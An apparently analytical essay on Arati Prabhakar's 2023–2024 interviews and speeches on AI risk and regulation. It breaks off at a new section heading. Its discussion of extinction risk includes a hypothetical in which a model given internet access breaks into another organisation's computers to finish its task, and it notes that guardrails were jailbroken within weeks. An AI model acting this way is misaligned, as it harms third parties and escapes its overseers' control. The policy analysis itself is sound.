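# Arati Prabhakar's interviews and speeches on AI, 2023–2024

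## Who Arati Prabhakar is and where she spoke about AI

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer and applied physicist who was President Joe Biden's science adviser from October 2022 to January 2025. Over the same period she directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research across the federal government. She has said that when Biden interviewed her in the summer of 2022, she was attracted by his work on clean energy, infrastructure and chip manufacturing. Eight weeks after she started the job, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code) widely known. "My first year got hijacked by AI", she said in The Verge's *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), adding that she meant this in the best possible way. In the two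 years after ChatGPT's release, she explained the administration's AI policy to Congress, think tanks, conference audiences and podcast hosts.

### Her career

Prabhakar's family moved from New Delhi to the United States when she was three, and she grew up in Texas. In Steven Levy's WIRED interview, *Meet the Woman Who Showed President Biden ChatGPT* (2024), she recalled that her mother used to begin sentences with "When you get your PhD and become an academic". She earned a PhD in applied physics at Caltech in 1984, with a thesis on semiconductor materials, but found little joy in laboratory work. She went to Washington as a congressional fellow at the Office of Technology Assessment, expecting to stay a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How does this country do big things?* (2023). Her study of microelectronics research there led in 1986 to a job at DARPA, the Defense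 Department's agency for high-risk research.

In 1993, at 34, she became head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. She then spent 15 years in Silicon Valley, mostly in venture capital but also at technology companies. She returned to DARPA as its director in 2012, left in January 2017, and founded a nonprofit called Actuate in 2019.

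Prabhakar's work at DARPA and in venture capital bears on how she talked about AI. DARPA was using machine learning well before chatbots. In the Brookings Institution's *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), she remembered researchers there applying it to patterns of cyber intrusion and to sorting the antibodies of an Ebola survivor. She said the technology was not much good with speech, translation or text at the time. So she already had a broader idea of what AI was for when ChatGPT appeared. She had also worked on both sides of the argument about spreading technology. When cheap copies of powerful models began to circulate in 2023, she remarked in the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that she would have called this democratising the technology as a venture capitalist and proliferation at the Defense Department, and she thought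 both words were accurate.

### What OSTP can and cannot do

As director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), Prabhakar had "a staff job to the president first and foremost" and was not a regulator. When The Verge's interviewer asked whether she got to spend money on research projects or tell people to stop things, she answered, "No, I don't do that." She had previously run DARPA and NIST, agencies with their own budgets and programmes. OSTP had "a very tiny budget" and about 140 people, almost all on loan from other parts of government, universities or nonprofits.

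She described her duties as advising the president on anything that touched science or technology and looking after the country's whole research system, especially the federal part. In her Brookings talk, she put the federal part at almost $200 billion a year. Other agencies spend that money. Her office helped the president find people to run them, watched for problems that crossed their boundaries, such as the security of university research, and looked for gaps. It relied on others to fill those gaps. She told The Verge that agencies could act within their existing powers and funds, the president could sign an executive order, or the White House could ask Congress for a law.

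OSTP published its best-known AI document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in the week Prabhakar arrived. This non-binding statement of principles was developed while Alondra Nelson was running the office. Nelson had stepped in after the previous director, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022 over his treatment of staff. Prabhakar was also unable to fill every post she was responsible for. Levy pressed her on why the United States still had no chief technology officer, and she blamed the financial holdings of most people who work in technology. Levy found it hard to believe that nobody in the country qualified, and asked whether the job was simply a low priority. "We spent a lot of time working on that and haven't succeeded," she replied.

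### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

Journalists most liked to hear how Prabhakar had shown ChatGPT to President Biden, a story she told most fully to Levy. Biden had recently given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts, and at the ceremony he had joked about a lawsuit between Delaware, his own state, and New Jersey, Springsteen's. Prabhakar had never heard of the case. She and her colleagues thought it would make a good test, so they brought a laptop into the Oval Office and asked ChatGPT to explain the dispute to a first grader. The answer began "OK, kiddo" and compared the case to a fight with someone. Next they asked for a legal brief to the Supreme Court and got what she called a very formal legal analysis. Then they had ChatGPT write a song about the case in Springsteen's style, though she later told The Verge that it wrote only the lyrics. They also used an image generator to make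 a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk. In Quartz's retelling, Biden chose the first question, but by Prabhakar's account her team picked the topic.

Prabhakar recalled that Biden's reaction was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She used the moment to explain how ChatGPT worked. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on text to predict what comes next, and she wanted the president to see a computer system making "startlingly good statistical predictions" rather than magic. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she recalled that he "immediately went to" how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing, and what the implications and risks were.

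The best guess is that the demonstration took place in the last ten days of March 2023. WIRED dates it to that month, while a newsletter from MIT Technology Review puts it in 2022. It cannot have happened in 2022, because it was built on a joke Biden made to Springsteen on 21 March 2023. In his *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts and the National Humanities Medal* (2023), Biden told the singer that Delaware owned the river up to the high-water mark in New Jersey, so he might claim him for Delaware. The demonstration probably did not come much later, since on 4 May ThePrint carried a Reuters report in which an unnamed White House official said that Biden had been briefed on ChatGPT and had experimented with it, though the official may have meant another occasion. TIME's "six months" before the October executive order would point to April, and Biden was discussing AI by then.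 *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that his council of outside science advisers talked to him about the subject on 4 April. But Prabhakar told Levy that the president had "just" been at the ceremony, which makes late March more likely.

It is harder to establish how much the demonstration mattered. TIME suggested that the executive order might not have happened without Prabhakar. But nearly everything known about the meeting comes from her own accounts, given a year or more later, and the White House already had AI work under way, including the *Blueprint* and a risk-management framework that NIST published in early 2023. Prabhakar herself made a more modest claim. When Levy asked which issues had engaged Biden most after the demonstration, she said the main change was in his sense of urgency.

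Biden signed the order, which was about 20,000 words long, on 30 October 2023. Prabhakar outlined it two weeks later in Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), an event at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Biden told NIST to develop ways to test whether AI models are safe and effective. He set up a screening system for orders of synthetic genetic material, which a terrorist might use to make a pathogen, and required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models. He also told the Labor Department to write guidance on employers who monitor workers with AI and on bias in hiring by federal contractors. Other parts covered labelling genuine government content, recruiting AI specialists into public service, and a pilot to give researchers computing power and data. The White House budget office followed with draft rules for the government's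 use of AI. By the spring of 2024, Prabhakar told Levy, agencies had met their 90-day deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day Prabhakar left office.

### Where she spoke

Her main appearances on AI run from spring 2023 to the end of 2024. An early one was the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House OSTP Director Dr. Arati Prabhakar* (2023), a twenty-minute stage conversation. MeriTalk reported that she said there that AI was already taking a lot of her time. That August she spoke to the Associated Press before a public exercise in red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) at the DEF CON hacker convention. Fortune published the interview as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks...* (2023).

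The podcasts came later and let her speak at greater length. Justin Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*, interviewed her for Tech Policy Press just before AI Aspirations, a conference she hosted on public uses of AI. That autumn she discussed research funding and AI on the Washington AI Network podcast, in Tammy Haddad's *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2024). In November she gave a talk at MIT, which MIT News covered, and as her term was ending she gave MIT Technology Review an exit interview.

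| Date | Outlet or host | Format | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Milken Institute | Stage conversation | Global Conference |
| 19 July 2023 | Aspen Security Forum | Panel | Annual forum, with a Google executive |
| 21 August 2023 | Associated Press, in Fortune | Interview | DEF CON red-teaming exercise |
| 14 September 2023 | House Oversight subcommittee | Written testimony | Hearing on federal agencies' use of AI |
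| 14 November 2023 | Carnegie Endowment | Prepared remarks and conversation | Two weeks after the executive order |
| 1 May 2024 | WIRED | Interview | Conversation at her California home |
| 12 June 2024 | Tech Policy Press | Podcast | Eve of the AI Aspirations conference |
| 13 June 2024 | OSTP | Opening remarks | AI Aspirations conference |
| July 2024 | The Verge | *Decoder* podcast | Recorded in late June |
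| 30 July 2024 | Brookings Institution | Stage conversation | Event on US research and AI |
| 5 September 2024 | TIME | Short profile | List of 100 influential people in AI |
| 23 October 2024 | Washington AI Network | Podcast | Interview on federal research and AI |
| 20 November 2024 | MIT | Talk | Survey of US science and technology |
| Late 2024 | MIT Technology Review | Exit interview | End of her term |

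She also spoke at two Fortune conferences. The magazine reported on the first, in July 2023, and Sternlicht (2023) covered the second, that December. In October 2024 she argued for federal research spending at AEI, a conservative think tank, in *A Conversation with Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (2024). Her last appearance of this kind was at George Washington University, six days before she left office, according to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025).

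### Official statements and personal ones

Among these appearances, the written texts are the most reliable guide to what the administration thought, but they reveal the least about Prabhakar herself. The *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023) gave the House subcommittee three messages, all about what AI meant to Biden or what government was doing about it, and included three sentences on her own career. At Carnegie she credited Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris with the goal of managing AI's risks to seize its benefits. She used almost the same words with Hendrix the following June and at Brookings in July. Such statements are very good evidence of the White House line, but much weaker evidence of what she would have said without an agreed line.

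Prabhakar's wording was looser when she spoke live. In her testimony she called AI "one of the most powerful technologies of our time", and in the Carnegie text she called it one of the most consequential. On stage at Aspen she called it the most powerful technological force of our times, and at Brookings the most consequential technology, a description she attributed to Biden and Harris. The missing "one of" is not enough evidence to conclude that her views changed.

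The transcripts need care too. The Brookings transcript is uncorrected and reads "I was already in our lives" where she plainly said "AI". Aspen Security Forum warns that software produced its transcript and that there may be errors. The Verge and Tech Policy Press lightly edited theirs. In TIME and the Associated Press, a reporter chose which of her sentences to print. Publication dates can also mislead. She recorded the *Decoder* interview days before the first presidential debate of 2024, but it came out after the debate had upended the campaign.

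She seldom marked a view as her own. She did so when Levy asked about Google employees who object to defence contracts: "My personal view is that our national security is essential for all of us." She used the same phrase with The Verge about proposals to control AI models themselves, rather than what people do with them. The second case matters more for AI policy because she said people in government were still trying to work out that question. Elsewhere it is harder to tell her own views from official policy, since she often said "I think" while setting out the policy. She sometimes said when there was no policy. Asked whether the administration had a position on training AI models on copyrighted work as fair use, she said: "Not that I'm aware of."

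Prabhakar gave every interview and speech in the table, even the exit interview, while she still worked for Biden. They should be read with that in mind, because a serving adviser can say little in public about where she thinks the president got it wrong.

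## Which AI risks she put first, and the case for a different order

In her Carnegie speech of November 2023, Prabhakar called AI "one of the most consequential technologies of our times". People who paraphrase her often drop the "one of", as she did herself at Aspen and Brookings. She dropped it again in a talk at the University of Maryland a few weeks before she left office, according to Maryland Today's *White House Science Policy Leader Cites Dangers, Opportunities at Presidential Forum* (2024), which quotes her as saying that generative AI "is the most powerful and consequential technology of our time". The quotation begins at the verb, so the words "generative AI" are the reporter's. She may well have said "AI", because she usually kept the two apart. When Hendrix suggested that she did not want people to treat AI as a synonym for generative AI, she agreed that this was part of her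 aim.

She thought AI mattered so much because of its breadth. She explained at Carnegie that chatbots learn from language, but other models learn from sensors, scientific instruments, financial records or people's clicks online, so people can use them in almost every field. She said each application "comes with a bright and a dark side". AI can make cars safer, but it can also lull drivers into complacency. It can help biologists design cures, or help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. Banks can use it to process loan applications faster, but may also build discrimination into their decisions.

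She drew a lesson from this about responsibility. *Her job*, Harvey's (2024) profile for E&E News, quotes her as saying that any powerful new technology is "value-neutral" and that "we humans are the ones who have values". At Maryland, she contrasted two uses of facial recognition in a way that fits that view. She called wrongful arrests caused by faulty matches "unbearable", but praised voluntary, narrow airport screening that deletes the images at once. But the university's president had just given her a harder case. A colleague of his, a person of colour, could not open a bank account because a chatbot could not process her passport. People chose to use the chatbot, so human choice played a part, but presumably nobody at the bank intended the harm.

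### The four categories

Prabhakar set out her fullest list of risks in her September 2023 testimony to the House subcommittee, where she sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Her examples |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and fraud | Realistic fakes that deceive individuals, manipulate markets or defraud older people; doubts about genuine video evidence in court |
| Safety and security | Crashes of automated vehicles; battlefield errors; easier cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; new biological threats |
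| Privacy, civil rights and other human rights | Less accurate diagnoses for Black people; higher mortgage rates for Hispanic people; surveillance; censorship by authoritarian governments |
| Jobs and the economy | Lost jobs; wider inequality as skill requirements change; physical or psychological harm at work; copyright disputes; dominant companies that control computing power and data |

Under safety and security, she said that many of the risks at the time came from the limits and errors of AI systems and from people misapplying them. She also said that as the technology improved, it would lower the skill an attacker needed. She did not mention the risk of a capable system pursuing something its makers never wanted, which worries many of the researchers who rank extinction as the top risk.

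She varied the order of the categories and did not use it as a ranking. In Congress she began with fakes and fraud, but when she spoke to Harvey she began with safety and security. In the August 2023 interview that Fortune published, she started with people coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, a risk she called "big and obvious", and then turned to subtler harms. One was the loss of privacy when someone combines many pieces of data that each reveal little alone. She gave Levy the same four categories in 2024 and told him that the risks would appear "in different ways for different people over different timelines".

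She also thought generative AI got too much of the blame in the debate about false information. She told The Verge that little had held back the spread of bad information before chatbots arrived. An older kind of AI was already choosing what people saw in their feeds by learning what would keep them engaged. She wanted privacy law partly because it might slow the spread of bad information. A more modest measure was to help people recognise what was real. In December 2023 Sternlicht quoted her as saying that every citizen should be able to tell whether an image or video released by the government was authentic.

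The four categories did not include the environment. When Hendrix asked about AI's electricity use, Prabhakar said the problem was real and growing, but that data centres still used a fairly small share of the national supply. She called the projections' error bars "huge" and said she hoped the new demand would speed up the building of clean energy.

### Catastrophe in weeks, years and lifetimes

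By the autumn of 2023 people in AI policy often talked about catastrophe, and at Carnegie Prabhakar extended the term to slower harms. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a biological attack planned with AI, could bring disaster to a whole society in weeks or months. Distorted information might take years to wear away people's trust in one another and "even the idea of truth itself". Discrimination could take decades, because a parent who is refused a job or a mortgage has worse prospects, and so do the children. If people used AI to automate discrimination at scale, she said, it could be "catastrophic to the very idea of America".

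This is a good argument for keeping slow harms on the list, because a harm that builds up over thirty years is easy to overlook and can still ruin lives. It helps less in deciding what to deal with first. An engineered pandemic might kill millions, whereas damage to the idea of America harms an ideal, even if many people also lose income and homes. She used the same word for both and gave no estimate of how likely or how large any of these catastrophes would be.

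### The "today problem"

In May 2024 Prabhakar singled out one harm, sexual images that people make with AI without the consent of the person shown. "Everyone was speculating about where the first real harms would come," she told the Associated Press about the arrival of generative AI. "And I think we have the answer" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024, *The White House is pleading with Big Tech*). Most of the victims were women and girls, and she also mentioned gay teenagers.

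A month later she drew on this in her interview with The Verge, arguing that people who discussed AI tended to place its devastating harms in the future when such harms were already happening. People had used intimate images to ruin lives before AI, but image generators let them make fake nudes at a tremendous rate. "The machines don't have to make huge advances in capability for that to happen," she said. "That's a today problem, and we need to get after it right now."

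Her claim that this harm came first applies only to generative AI, since she had spoken of earlier wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. She told Hendrix there was "some evidence" of an alarming rise but gave no figures. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread in January 2024, that teenagers had made nudes of their classmates, and that federal prosecutors had charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make thousands of sexual images of minors. These cases leave little doubt that the harm was serious, but they cannot show that it was larger than, say, fraud with cloned voices.

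Her remedy was to ask companies for help. In *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024), Prabhakar and Jennifer Klein, then director of the White House Gender Policy Council, suggested that payment firms cut off sites and apps whose main business was this kind of abuse, and that cloud providers and app stores act against services marketed for undressing people in photographs. They also suggested that makers of phone software build in protections against sharing private images, and that platforms join services that help victims get images taken down.

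All of this was voluntary. Prabhakar usually gave the example of payment firms, some of which already had terms that ruled out such customers but did not enforce them, while others had no such terms. She told Hendrix and The Verge that industry had responded well, but did not name a company. Klein was blunter about the limits, telling the Associated Press that voluntary promises did not change "the underlying need for Congress to take action".

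In 2025, after both of them had left the White House, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers real and AI-generated intimate images of adults and children. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the law makes non-consensual images a crime and requires covered platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Platforms now have a legal duty where Prabhakar could only ask for cooperation, but the law puts no similar duty on the payment firms and app stores that she had hoped would cut off the trade. The Council calls the law's measures "first steps" and wants guidance for the federal agencies that must carry it out. It also criticises the later administration's AI plan for embracing open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, without guarding against their risks. In 2024, Prabhakar had said that the abuse did not divide neatly between open and proprietary systems.

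### The nurses' complaint

Hendrix confronted her with another present harm the day before the AI Aspirations conference, where speakers would talk about treating cancer and forecasting the weather. He had recently heard Hannah Bauman, an advocate for the union National Nurses United, say that "the rhetoric of abundance" worried nurses. Officials and companies promised that AI would cure cancer, but nurses' experience in hospitals, as Hendrix retold it, was that employers were using AI to turn them into something like gig workers, who ticked boxes on a screen and lost the habit of making their own decisions.

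Prabhakar said the hospital example got "to the heart of it". She called the use of AI to watch workers one of the technology's darker sides and said it could in some cases "even dehumanize jobs". She added that generative AI now threatened creative professions that people had once thought safe from computers. In the past, she said, technology had let people do more and earn more, but it had also hollowed out or eliminated jobs. She said the effect of AI would depend on how employers introduced it, and she wanted workers and unions to have a part in that.

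Prabhakar took the complaint seriously but shifted its focus slightly, speaking mostly about surveillance and jobs. Bauman's point, at least in Hendrix's account, was about professional judgment, because a nurse who follows a screen may miss what it leaves out, and then the patient suffers as well. Prabhakar did not say what a nurse could do if the hospital refused to listen, and the 2023 executive order offered little help with that, since it told the Labor Department to write guidelines for employers.

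### Three dimensions of capability and risk

In the summer of 2024 it was common to wonder whether AI had stopped improving. The Verge's interviewer thought capabilities had levelled off and asked whether large language models could live up to expectations. Prabhakar said she did not know. But she thought people were having an oversimplified conversation about where new capabilities, and the risks that accompany them, come from. She offered three dimensions:

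- **More data and more computation.** Companies build ever larger general models. This, she said, had dominated the conversation.
- **Different kinds of data.** Developers can train models on biological, scientific or sensor data, or on administrative records about people, and each kind brings its own capabilities and dangers.
- **Systems that act.** Nobody ever deals with a bare AI model, because even a chatbot is a model inside a larger system. Some of those systems act in the online or physical world, and her examples were a self-driving car and a missile.

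The size of a model is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A small model that steers a missile may do more harm than a much larger one that only writes text. The 2023 executive order's main reporting rule for AI developers used a compute threshold, so it chiefly tracked size. Prabhakar knew this, and described the rule to The Verge as a way for the government to notice where big advances might come from.

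She also seems to have had little interest in measuring AI models against human intelligence, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others did. The podcast's description of her October 2024 interview with Haddad calls her "disinterested" in that approach but gives no reason. She had told The Verge that a model's scores on standardised tests reveal little about what happens when people use it, which may be part of the explanation.

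General models have improved greatly since 2024 instead of plateauing, so the people who focused on scale were watching something important. Developers have also connected those models to tools and let them work alone for long periods, which makes her point about systems that take actions more urgent than when she made it.

### Andreessen's case against delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, ranked the risks differently. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them, had it not been held back, was a form of murder. Levy paraphrased this argument to Prabhakar in 2024. She had heard of the manifesto but had not read it.

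"That's such an oversimplified view of the world," she replied. She said people had always used powerful technologies for good and ill. In her experience, progress came only after a lot of work and many human choices about how to use a technology, when not to use it, who should have access and how to manage the downsides.

This answers the idea that progress takes care of itself, but not Andreessen's argument that delay leads to deaths. If AI can find a drug that saves thousands of people a year, delaying it by a year means thousands die, and Prabhakar believed in such drugs as firmly as he did. At her last public event in office, GW Today reported, she imagined AI helping to design drugs for seemingly intractable diseases in months instead of decades. She came closest to granting his point in an interview with The Verge, when the talk turned to restricting powerful models. "No action comes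 without a cost," she said, and she asked whether restrictions might slow the design of breakthrough drugs. So the two disagreed less about the benefits than about whether people would get them without safeguards. A drug that a careless developer rushes out can also kill people, and Andreessen's argument, as Levy put it to her, leaves out those deaths.

### The researchers who put extinction first

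In 2023 hundreds of AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They declared, as quoted in Foreign Policy, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say that extinction should come before every present harm. A report that the company Gladstone AI released in March 2024, introduced in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, went further and warned of "entirely new categories" of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. The report defined catastrophic risks as events up to and including human extinction, a much narrower use of the word than Prabhakar's at Carnegie.

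*The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, featured the AI safety researchers Connor Leahy and Nate Soares. They think the uncontrolled development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) threatens human extinction, and they want an international ban. Part of their case is that developers train today's systems instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot be sure what a system will try to do. If developers get this wrong with a system that can outwit them, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. The researchers therefore think it unsafe to wait for harm to appear.

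The Verge's interviewer told Prabhakar he had heard AI companies argue that, without regulation, market pressure would drive them to build something that might kill everyone. He asked whether she believed this and said that, as a policymaker, she needed a position. She replied that she had one, and that she found it ironic to hear that "it's the end of the world, and therefore we have to drive." The rest of her answer, in which she said "We're not philosophers," was about the breadth of AI, the need to be clear about specific applications, and the harms already under way.

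The remark about irony is a fair criticism of the companies. In 2023 Foreign Policy asked why such worried people did not simply stop, and answered that this is "easier said than done", partly because AI has so many benefits. But a company can be inconsistent and still be right about the danger, and the irony does not apply to people who want the work banned. Prabhakar also never told the interviewer whether she thought extinction was possible. She wanted to act on present problems and also "lay the ground" for avoiding later ones, and she warned in the same conversation that biological weapons would become easier to build unless people worked to prevent it.

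The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. It makes sense to begin with the teenagers whom deepfakes are hurting now if governments can see other dangers growing in time to respond. But if the worst danger comes with little warning, or the safeguards take many years to develop, preparation also needs to start now. Prabhakar's argument shows that present harms deserve immediate action, but it gives no reason to think that later ones can wait.

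The two sides come closest on her third dimension. Suppose a company gives a capable model a task and internet access, and the model breaks into another organisation's computers because that helps it finish. The harm would come from a model inside a system that could act, which is where she told people to look. But no user would have intended the break-in, and the model would have been good at what it did. She did not mention such a case in her testimony, where she attributed cyberattacks to malicious people and most other dangers to AI that worked badly. The researchers who fear extinction worry about failures like this break-in, but in a system too capable for anyone to stop.

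## What she wanted government to regulate, and the case for controlling the models

Prabhakar asked payment firms and app stores to help curb fake nudes because they could act at once, while Congress might take years. She divided the work on other AI risks in much the same way. Companies would make voluntary commitments straight away, federal agencies would enforce existing laws, and Congress would pass new ones to fill the gaps.

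### Companies, agencies and Congress

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. Among other things, they promised to test their systems before release, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Prabhakar told the House subcommittee that these promises would "serve as a bridge to regulation". In an Associated Press interview that Fortune published that August, the reporter asked which commitments had been hard to get. She named none, but said that voluntary commitments were "only one part of it" and that, even for companies with the best intentions, the market was "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go". A company that spends months on extra testing, for example, may lose customers to one that doesn't.

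Agencies could act under existing law. At Carnegie she pointed out that four of them, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, had reminded businesses in April 2023 that using AI "doesn't get you off the hook". She also told Congress that she hoped states and businesses would copy draft White House rules for the government's own use of AI. Under those rules, an agency that wanted AI to help decide who received benefits would first have to deal with discrimination in the system and give people a way to appeal.

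She wanted Congress to pass laws on privacy, on protecting children online and on AI's harms more broadly, but she was vague about the last. Nilay Patel, who interviewed her for The Verge, asked whether such a law would punish the people who misuse AI tools or restrict the companies that make them. She said she wanted to "reframe your question into a system", because no single measure would fix the problem. That is fair, but a law has to specify who must obey it. Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor a broad AI law before she left office. For harms that existing law did not cover, the government therefore relied heavily on promises whose limits she had already described.

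### Medicines before clinical trials

Regulators also need a way to find out whether an AI system is safe. Prabhakar explained this problem by comparing AI to medicine, most fully in the Associated Press interview. The reporter asked her how realistic it was to want explainable AI models, as Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, did. She replied that the models are black boxes by nature, but that most of the risks people live with come from things they cannot explain. She took a medicine every day, though she could not predict exactly how it would interact with her cells. Before clinical trials, she said, someone could sell a powder that "might make you better or it might kill you". Trials gave people enough evidence to use drugs without fully understanding how they worked.

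She refined the comparison when she spoke to Hendrix in June 2024. She said trials are not perfect, but they establish when a drug is safe and effective enough for people with a given disease. An AI model likewise has to be safe enough for its specific use, and giving medical advice requires a much higher standard than suggesting ideas for poems.

This is a good answer to the demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Similarly, a hospital can test an AI system for reading scans without knowing how it works, by checking its answers against known diagnoses.

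The comparison with drugs works less well for a general model. A drug company tests one substance, at set doses, for a particular disease. A chatbot's developer cannot list all its uses in advance, and good results on medical questions reveal little about whether it would help a novice attack a power grid. Unlike patients, some chatbot users also work hard to get dangerous results from the product.

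Prabhakar's analogy to clinical trials also poses a problem for her own position. Trials protect patients partly because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker has run them. She left that power out of her analogy. The 2023 executive order directed NIST to develop tests but gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed them. If anything, her analogy supports controlling the product before it goes on sale.

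Prabhakar acknowledged that the tests were poor. She said at Carnegie that users had broken many of the guardrails developers build to stop models from giving harmful answers, and had done so "within days or weeks of release". This was true of both proprietary and open systems. In 2024 she told The Verge that the AI Safety Institute was right to begin by getting companies to share their best practices for red teaming, but that those practices were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge". She wanted deep research on testing, and told Hendrix that the institute would need much more money.

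Poor tests are a problem for licensing models, because an inspector might approve a dangerous one or hold up a harmless one. They are just as much of a problem for regulating uses, because a bank or hospital cannot tell whether a model is safe enough for its purposes if nobody knows how to measure safety.

### Uses or models

Patel doubted that rules about use would be enough. He told Prabhakar that the government put almost no limits on what he could do with his laptop. Counterfeiting was a rare exception, because printer software won't print a dollar bill. If he could download an open model and get bomb-making instructions from it, he said, the other rules might not matter, and the government might have to put controls in the hardware.

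She asked him to hold that thought, saying he was describing controls on AI models while she had been talking about "the use by people who are doing things that create harm". Counterfeiting was illegal whether or not a printer blocked it, she said, and so was fraud. The difficulty was enforcing those laws, because AI lets offenders work at a scale that agencies struggle to keep up with.

She then gave two reasons for doubting that governments could or should control the models themselves. The practical reason was that a model is "a collection of weights", the numbers a developer sets by training it, which people can copy like any other software. "It's not like controlling nuclear materials," she said. The second reason was that almost every application, in her view, has a bright and a dark side. Controls on biological design tools could also hinder researchers who need them for "vexing problems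 in cancer", and a system that finds security holes is useful to the people who patch them.

She said the second reason was her own view, and neither reason was settled policy. When Patel asked whether computing was entering a more controlled era, she said she didn't know. She called it a "live topic" and said that controlling the technology might turn out to be like trying to hold water in your hand.

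Her approach suits fraud, because a court can punish the offender and order repayment. It is much weaker against an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late. For biological weapons, screening purchases of synthetic genetic material, as the 2023 executive order proposed, is better than either controlling models or waiting for a crime. Screening can stop an attacker who already has a design, and it leaves cancer researchers free to use the models. But a cyberattack has no similar checkpoint, because an attacker can plan and carry it out entirely online.

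### Free speech and copyright

Even a rule about how AI is used can be hard to write. Patel told Prabhakar that the First Amendment was "sort of in your way", because forbidding a computer to make certain things is a kind of speech regulation. His example was deepfakes of Biden or Trump during an election. She suggested that he ask Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had written a bill on such deepfakes, and said free speech had always had limits because abusing it can cause harm.

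Her reply is true but incomplete, because American courts keep those limits narrow and strongly protect political parody. This partly supports her preference for regulating uses. A law against a defined deception, such as a fake video that gives voters the wrong polling day, is easier to defend than an order that a tool never produce images of a candidate.

Copyright was different because it was unclear what existing law allowed. Music companies had sued several AI firms a few days earlier for training on their songs. Patel, a former copyright lawyer, asked whether copyright might regulate the industry more than any White House policy. Prabhakar didn't know, but called copyright "my best example of new ground". She was also thinking about medicine, where drug companies each hold clinical data that could help train a model to design better drugs. She doubted they would pool it until they agreed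 on how they would be paid.

Patel said drug companies could negotiate before anyone used their data, whereas AI companies had trained on the public web first and offered people a way to opt out later. Prabhakar said the question was in the courts and "not sorted at all right now".

### Falling costs and the compute threshold

The falling cost of models strengthened Prabhakar's practical objection to controlling them. She said at Carnegie that estimates of the training cost for the new models OpenAI and Anthropic released in March 2023 ranged from many tens of millions of dollars to over $100 million. But MosaicML, a start-up, had spent only $450,000 to match GPT-3's performance, while GPT-3 had cost OpenAI over $4 million. Developers could also adapt an openly released Meta model in a few hours, for as little as $100. One adapted model answered questions about Indian law, and another could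 pass a US medical licensing exam.

These figures are good evidence that AI capabilities become cheap soon after they first appear, but weaker evidence about the most advanced models. MosaicML was catching up with a model from 2020, and the $100 versions depended on an original model that Meta had paid for. Prabhakar said they were not the next frontier. So a government could still monitor the few companies able to spend $100 million, if it accepted that what they built would spread.

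President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold for reporting AI models to the government. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to inform the Commerce Department and share its red-teaming results. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performed a million billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. The threshold was much lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies above either threshold had to report, but did not need permission to continue.

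In June 2024, Patel asked Prabhakar whether the government had learned anything from the safety results. She replied, "I am not aware that we've yet hit that threshold," though she thought it was close. When he asked what she hoped to learn from them, she talked mostly about how hard safety is to measure.

A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed systems far more capable than any that existed when Biden signed the order. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN feared that this was very bad news for international agreements based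 on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

This supports Prabhakar's point about efficiency and shows that computation is a poor trigger for regulation. It does not rule out regulating models, since there are other things to measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, to use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model more capable without changing its score.

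### The case for controlling the models

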